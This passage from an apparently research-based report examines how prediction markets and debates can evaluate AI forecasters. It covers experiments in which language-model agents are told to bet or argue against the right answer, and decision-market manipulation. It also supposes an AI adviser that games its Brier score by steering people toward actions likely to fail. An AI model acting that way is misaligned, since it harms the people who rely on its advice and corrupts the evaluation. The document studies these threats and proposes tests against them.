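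If the counterparty's errors are unrelated to the system's, it earns as much on average as a perfectly informed counterparty, although it is no more accurate than the system. Its profits vary more because its errors make its stakes larger. An examiner who cannot find a more accurate forecaster than the system may therefore do well to use one that makes unrelated errors. The percentages are only illustrative for language models, because Begin and colleagues measured whether answers were right or wrong, not how large the errors in probabilities were.

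### Markets and debates with malicious agents

Begin and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the ten agents are malicious. They told these agents to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it. In the debate version, each agent gave an answer with reasons, read the others' responses and answered again. Unlike the debates described earlier, this version has no separate judge. One copy of the model answering alone was right 70.2% of the time:

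| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Accuracy of the market | Accuracy of the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when honest agents were in the majority, probably because they could correct each other's reasoning. When nine of the ten were malicious, misleading arguments spread and accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would give. Only the difference with nine malicious agents is clearly larger than the margins of error. The result with nine honest agents is less certain because the margins overlap slightly. Begin and colleagues report the same 67.6% for a market with ten honest agents, so a single malicious trader may have made no difference, or one of the figures may be a mistake.

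In a further experiment, the software cancelled malicious traders' bets whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With nine malicious traders, this rule raised the market's accuracy from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as the market deterring its attackers, since overturning a confident price takes a lot of money. But the traders did not choose to stop, and a manipulator who cared only about the price would have kept betting. The honest agents were also heavily overconfident, which made them bet aggressively and strengthened the effect.

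The comparison uses only one small model and questions with two possible answers. Current leading models are far more capable and might either detect misleading arguments or produce more convincing ones. The results are a reason to check for shared errors, but the percentages may not apply to forecasts of real events.

### Bets on advice

Traders can also manipulate forecasts that determine what people do. In a decision market, traders bet on how each possible action would turn out, and a decision-maker takes the action with the best price. Nobody can observe how a rejected action would have turned out, so the market refunds the bets on it. A trader therefore loses no money by betting dishonestly on an action that is then rejected.

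Suppose a town uses such a market to decide whether to replace or repair a bridge. Market prices imply a 0.80 chance of success for replacement and 0.30 for repair. The last trader before the decision knows that the replacement price is right but that repair has a 0.70 chance. If the trader honestly raises the price of repair to 0.70, the town still chooses replacement, so the trader gets a refund and earns nothing.

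The trader can do better by also pushing the price of replacement down to 0.60. The town then chooses repair, so the market refunds the false bet on replacement. With a liquidity of 100, the trader makes 33.9 on average from the bet on repair. The town ends up with a 70% chance of success when it could have had 80%.

Scoring an AI adviser by the accuracy of its forecasts creates the same temptation, because it can improve its score by steering people towards a predictable failure. If the adviser recommends an action with an 80% chance of success and forecasts 80%, its expected Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If it persuades people to take an action with a 2% chance and forecasts 2%, its expected score is about 0.02.

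The logarithmic rule does not prevent this. Hanson proved that under this rule, a bet on how repair would turn out does not change the market's estimate of the chance that the town will choose repair. But the town can still read the new price and change its mind.

### Restoring honest incentives by chance

The decision-maker can remove the temptation by sometimes choosing at random. Suppose the town commits to taking the action with the higher price 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. The market divides every gain or loss by the probability of the action the town took, which multiplies it by about 1.05 for the favoured action and by 20 for the other.

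The probability of each action now cancels out of a trader's expected profit. An honest trader who would make 33.9 on average if the town always chose repair still expects to make 33.9 when repair has only a 5% chance, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. Lying about replacement now loses the trader 9.2 on average, which reduces the expected profit to 24.7, so the trader no longer gains from changing the decision.

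Because some choices are random, the town sometimes takes the worse action. In the example, a 5% chance of losing 10 percentage points lowers the overall chance of success by half a point. The bets also become much riskier. If the town happens to choose repair and it fails, the honest trader loses 1,695 instead of 84.7. Reducing the random share to 1% would make the town take the worse action less often but multiply bets on the less favoured action by 100. Traders would need enough money to cover such losses, and the sponsor would face larger losses too.

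The town must also follow the random choice when it dislikes the result. If traders expect it to back out, they can again lie without losing money. Few people would accept a random choice about a major bridge, and a doctor could not ethically give a patient a treatment known to be worse just to keep an adviser honest. The method suits frequent, reversible decisions, such as which of two maintenance schedules to use on hundreds of similar roads. In a simulation, the examiner can run both choices, so randomising is unnecessary. None of this helps if the adviser has some other interest in the decision, such as a contract to repair the bridge.

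### Measuring the threats in practice

Settling the disagreement about price manipulation would require an experiment on large markets with real money. Researchers could push prices at random, as Rasooly and Rozzi did, and warn traders in half of the markets that someone may be manipulating the price. If warned traders corrected the pushes faster, and prices became more accurate than in untouched markets, the results would support Hanson and Oprea. The pushes would also have to vary in size, because the existing evidence covers only small ones.

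Exchanges hold most of the evidence on tampering with outcomes. They could list the contracts that depend on one instrument or one person's report and check whether unusual readings are more common when more money is at stake. This would catch crude tampering of the kind suspected in Paris, but not a change small enough to look natural.

An examiner could test how easily a developer could cheat by paying a team to reduce a system's measured losses without changing its forecasts. In a simulated market, the examiner knows the true probabilities, so any reduction would measure how weak the rules are. The team could then attack each safeguard, and the examiner could compare the safeguard's benefit with the burden it places on an honest system.

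Researchers could measure how much shared blind spots matter by collecting probabilities from several leading models and from human experts on the same unresolved questions. Once the outcomes are known, they could calculate how much each would have won by betting against the others. If copies of a model won much less from it than equally accurate people did, tests that rely on copies would miss a large share of its errors.
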